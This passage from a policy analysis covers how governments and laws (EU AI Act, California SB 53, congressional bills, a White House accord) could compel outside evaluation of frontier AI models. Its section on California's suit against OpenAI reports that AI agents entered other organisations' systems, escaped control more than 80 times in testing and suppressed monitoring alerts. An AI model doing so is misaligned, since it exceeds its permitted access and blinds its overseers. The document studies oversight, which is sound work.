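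In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. The institute had no statute that required developers to give it access. But that June, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and shared the results with its American counterpart.

The American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, put its arrangements in writing. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute was to receive their major new models before and after release, and to work with the companies on evaluation and reducing risks. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend to do and leaves either free to stop. The announcement included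 no minimum testing time and no penalty for holding a model back, so a court would have had little to enforce.

The institute's position was also insecure. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new task is to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI still depended on voluntary agreements in May 2026, and that industry sources had told the New York Times it had been "sidelined".

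In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models. Two days later, members of both parties in the House published a draft bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress had never formally authorised the centre. A future administration could therefore close it or change its purpose without a vote in Congress.

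### What a state tester has that a nonprofit lacks

A government can compare a model's answers with information that a nonprofit cannot legally see. For example, testers need some classified facts to judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon. A government can also pay for testing without asking developers or donors for money. The UK institute's technical team alone is about twice the size of METR.

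Governments can also hurt a company that refuses to cooperate. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Trump administration ended the standoff by lifting export controls on the models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company that has been through this has good reason to give government testers access, even under a voluntary agreement. METR, by contrast, can only stop working with a developer and, if its contract allows, tell the public why.

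These advantages haven't always given government testers more time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute, like Apollo Research, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The threat of regulation may help a tester get access, but the developer still sets the launch date.

Government testers have their own conflict of interest. NIST wants CAISI's work with foreign testing bodies to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it expects CAISI to advocate for US interests. An agency with these goals may hesitate to publish a finding that would damage a leading American company. It may also classify what it learns, which would inform the government but not the public.

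### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

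The external auditor checks only whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as the company intended without asking whether it is good enough. The auditor reports to the board, and the accord contains no commitment to tell the public anything.

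The accord also sets no technical standards for the audit, names no auditors, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and includes no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words in the accord and argues that every signatory already had all four layers, so the companies agreed to less than they had publicly demanded earlier that month.

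The accord changed the administration's position. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted evaluators because of their links to effective altruism. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". After the president signed the accord, it became harder for his officials to object to outside evaluation in principle.

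In early December the administration added dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will "aim to" have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Journalists can therefore ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But a company can still meet the deadline if it chooses the auditor itself and doesn't publish the terms.

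### What European law requires

The European Union has brought outside evaluation into law indirectly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm from weapons or loss of control. A developer can show that it complies by signing and following the EU's code of practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show the European Commission that it complies.

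Signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for an evaluator early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find a qualified one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

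The second exception could matter because there are so few evaluators. A developer that offered unattractive terms might get no applicants and then go ahead without an outside test. The Commission would have to decide whether the developer had made a genuine effort.

The code requires "appropriate" access, information and time, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels, suggesting that a minor update might need only black-box access and basic information, while a model with a large jump in abilities might need a full view of its internals. The requirement is still vague, but a regulator can interpret it and insist on that interpretation, which nobody can do with OpenAI's policy of working with third parties "when available and feasible".

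After releasing a model, signatories to the code must also give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not sue these evaluators or end their access for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing users' data. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The contract terms that OpenAI has published set no deadline for its approval.

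An evaluator can't sue under the code, so enforcement depends on the Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, demand access for them, and have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn. These powers are much stronger than any that a private evaluator has negotiated, though the Commission would need the staff and the political will to use them against American companies.

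### What the states require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The framework must cover how the developer uses outside assessors, and the developer's report on each new model must disclose how involved they were. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by disclosing that no outside assessors were involved.

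The law makes a developer's published promises enforceable. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one. Their main reason not to is the risk of public embarrassment.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and then checks their claims about those practices. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem to have the capacity for these checks.

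New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to let in an outsider. Its annual compliance audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for businesses. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily.

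### Three proposals in Congress

In early December, Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from June, when the draft Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws about AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

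The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the July version, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under this version a new Commerce official could license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could restrict a company that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, which still relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

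Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. At present, an evaluator that gets a model late has to cut its tests short because the launch goes ahead anyway. Under the Act, a developer that handed over a model late would delay its own launch.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even for internal use. Testing before internal use matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December.

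Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people or companies.

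State authority would back embedded evaluators under the SAFE draft, as it does bank examiners. METR's team at Anthropic lacks that backing. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If a developer's models were improving at twice the old rate, as METR estimates Anthropic's are, they would improve as much in those 18 months as they would have in three years at the old rate.

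The laws and proposals would make different promises enforceable:

| Law or proposal | What becomes enforceable | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Access and time for outside evaluators; limits on delaying publication after release; action on serious risks | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Action, as far as the developer's published framework promises it | State attorney general |
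| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | State attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Enough access for a yearly audit | The state |
| FRONTIER Act | Access for independent assessors; action when a model is dangerous | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Access and, indirectly, time; action before release | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Access for government evaluators; action to meet safety standards | Commerce Department; injured parties, through liability |

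The table omits confidentiality because evaluators' contracts already make it enforceable, and it lists publication only once. In describing the three American proposals, Hashim and colleagues mention no right for evaluators to publish. A law could therefore give the regulator everything it needs to act while outsiders learn less than they do from METR's reports.

Anthropic has also been lobbying for a law, and in October it showed members of Congress a draft bill, according to a CNA report that cites Politico. The bill would let developers pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's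 control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

The duty to report is valuable because it would let evaluators warn a regulator even under confidentiality terms like OpenAI's. But the draft would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing a law that would require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

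### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also act after the harm, under laws that weren't written for AI. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a large number of people. No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

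The penalties may be larger than they first appear, depending on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, together they would owe $400,000. It might count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation.

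Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An injunction would matter more than the money because it could in principle include outside monitoring, which OpenAI couldn't end the way it can end a contract with METR.

The claim about misleading statements also matters for voluntary promises. Evaluators can't sue over a chief executive's public pledge to host them, but an attorney general doesn't have to be a party to a promise to take legal action over it. If Bonta wins on this point, a developer that advertised independent testing but didn't allow it could face a similar suit.

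But Bonta built part of the case on what OpenAI had disclosed, including its report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that such disclosures are legally risky. Inviting an evaluator carries a similar risk, because investigators can also look in the evaluator's files, whatever agreements it has signed. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, plans to compel testimony from METR as well. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company couldn't avoid the risk by staying silent.

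### Researchers with no agreement

Most people who test AI models use the public version and have no contract with the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies. Their terms of service banned much safety research, such as trying to get a model past its safeguards, and researchers who did it anyway risked a suspended account or a lawsuit. None of the seven developers offered these researchers comprehensive protection.

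The same researchers proposed a "safe harbour", a commitment by developers not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting it in March 2024. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection, partly from companies' policies and partly from the US Justice Department. Developers could adopt a safe harbour themselves, but the brief also urges policymakers to make it a priority. The EU code's ban on retaliation comes close to a safe harbour.

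A safe harbour would produce evaluators who are more independent than those who deal repeatedly with a developer. They would have no special access or fee to lose, so the developer would have much less influence over what they write. They would also see much less. An outside researcher could show that a released model helps with a cyberattack, but could not have discovered what OpenAI's internal prototype was doing. Because criminals might pose as researchers, a safe harbour also needs conditions, such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it.

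### Objections to compulsion

Compulsory evaluation takes resources from both the developer and the state. Charnock and colleagues accept that outside evaluations take up developers' staff time, but they think common standards would save much of the time now spent negotiating terms. Few companies would need the most demanding evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and suggests that at this scale government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

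The state's costs are the more serious problem. The same commentary warns that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. An overstretched regulator would have to delay safe models or approve models it hadn't finished testing. It would also compete for staff with the companies it tests, and Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs now go straight into the private sector. Charging developers a fee, as the US does with drug companies, could pay for better salaries. Because developers couldn't choose another regulator, the fee would create less pressure to be lenient than one paid to a private evaluator.

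Developers also worry about leaks. More evaluators means more people who know their secrets, and some kinds of access reveal more than they appear to. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out the model's size. A government team with access to every developer would certainly interest foreign spies. But evaluators can work on the developer's premises and equipment, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. Developers have also given outsiders deep access voluntarily, which suggests they consider the risk manageable when they trust the people involved. A law could preserve some of that trust by letting a developer object to a particular evaluator for a stated security reason, with the regulator making the final decision.

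Another fear is that compulsory evaluation would become a formality, as Gujarat's pollution audits did. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that respond too early may entrench policies that don't work, and according to National Law Review, detailed technical rules are likely to become obsolete quickly. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring access, time and a right to publish, which evaluators will need whatever tests they use. Someone would still have to repeat some of the evaluators' work, because Gujarat's old system lacked that check.

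Finally, the companies may shape the rules to their own advantage. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the White House accord into law, the signatories would have written rules that they already met, while smaller rivals would have to pay to catch up. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, makes a milder version of this argument in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but notes that leading developers also face cheaper competitors. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration was considering in July a watchdog modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. An industry could easily come to dominate that kind of watchdog.

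People also move between the two sides. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, and the office needs people who understand the subject, but the moves show how few such people there are.

Capture can also happen when evaluation is voluntary, because developers then write the terms themselves and mostly keep them private. A bill is public, and opponents can try to amend it. Limiting the strictest duties to the largest developers, as California's law does, would help protect smaller rivals. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state attorney general could still take the companies to court if a federal regulator became too friendly with them.
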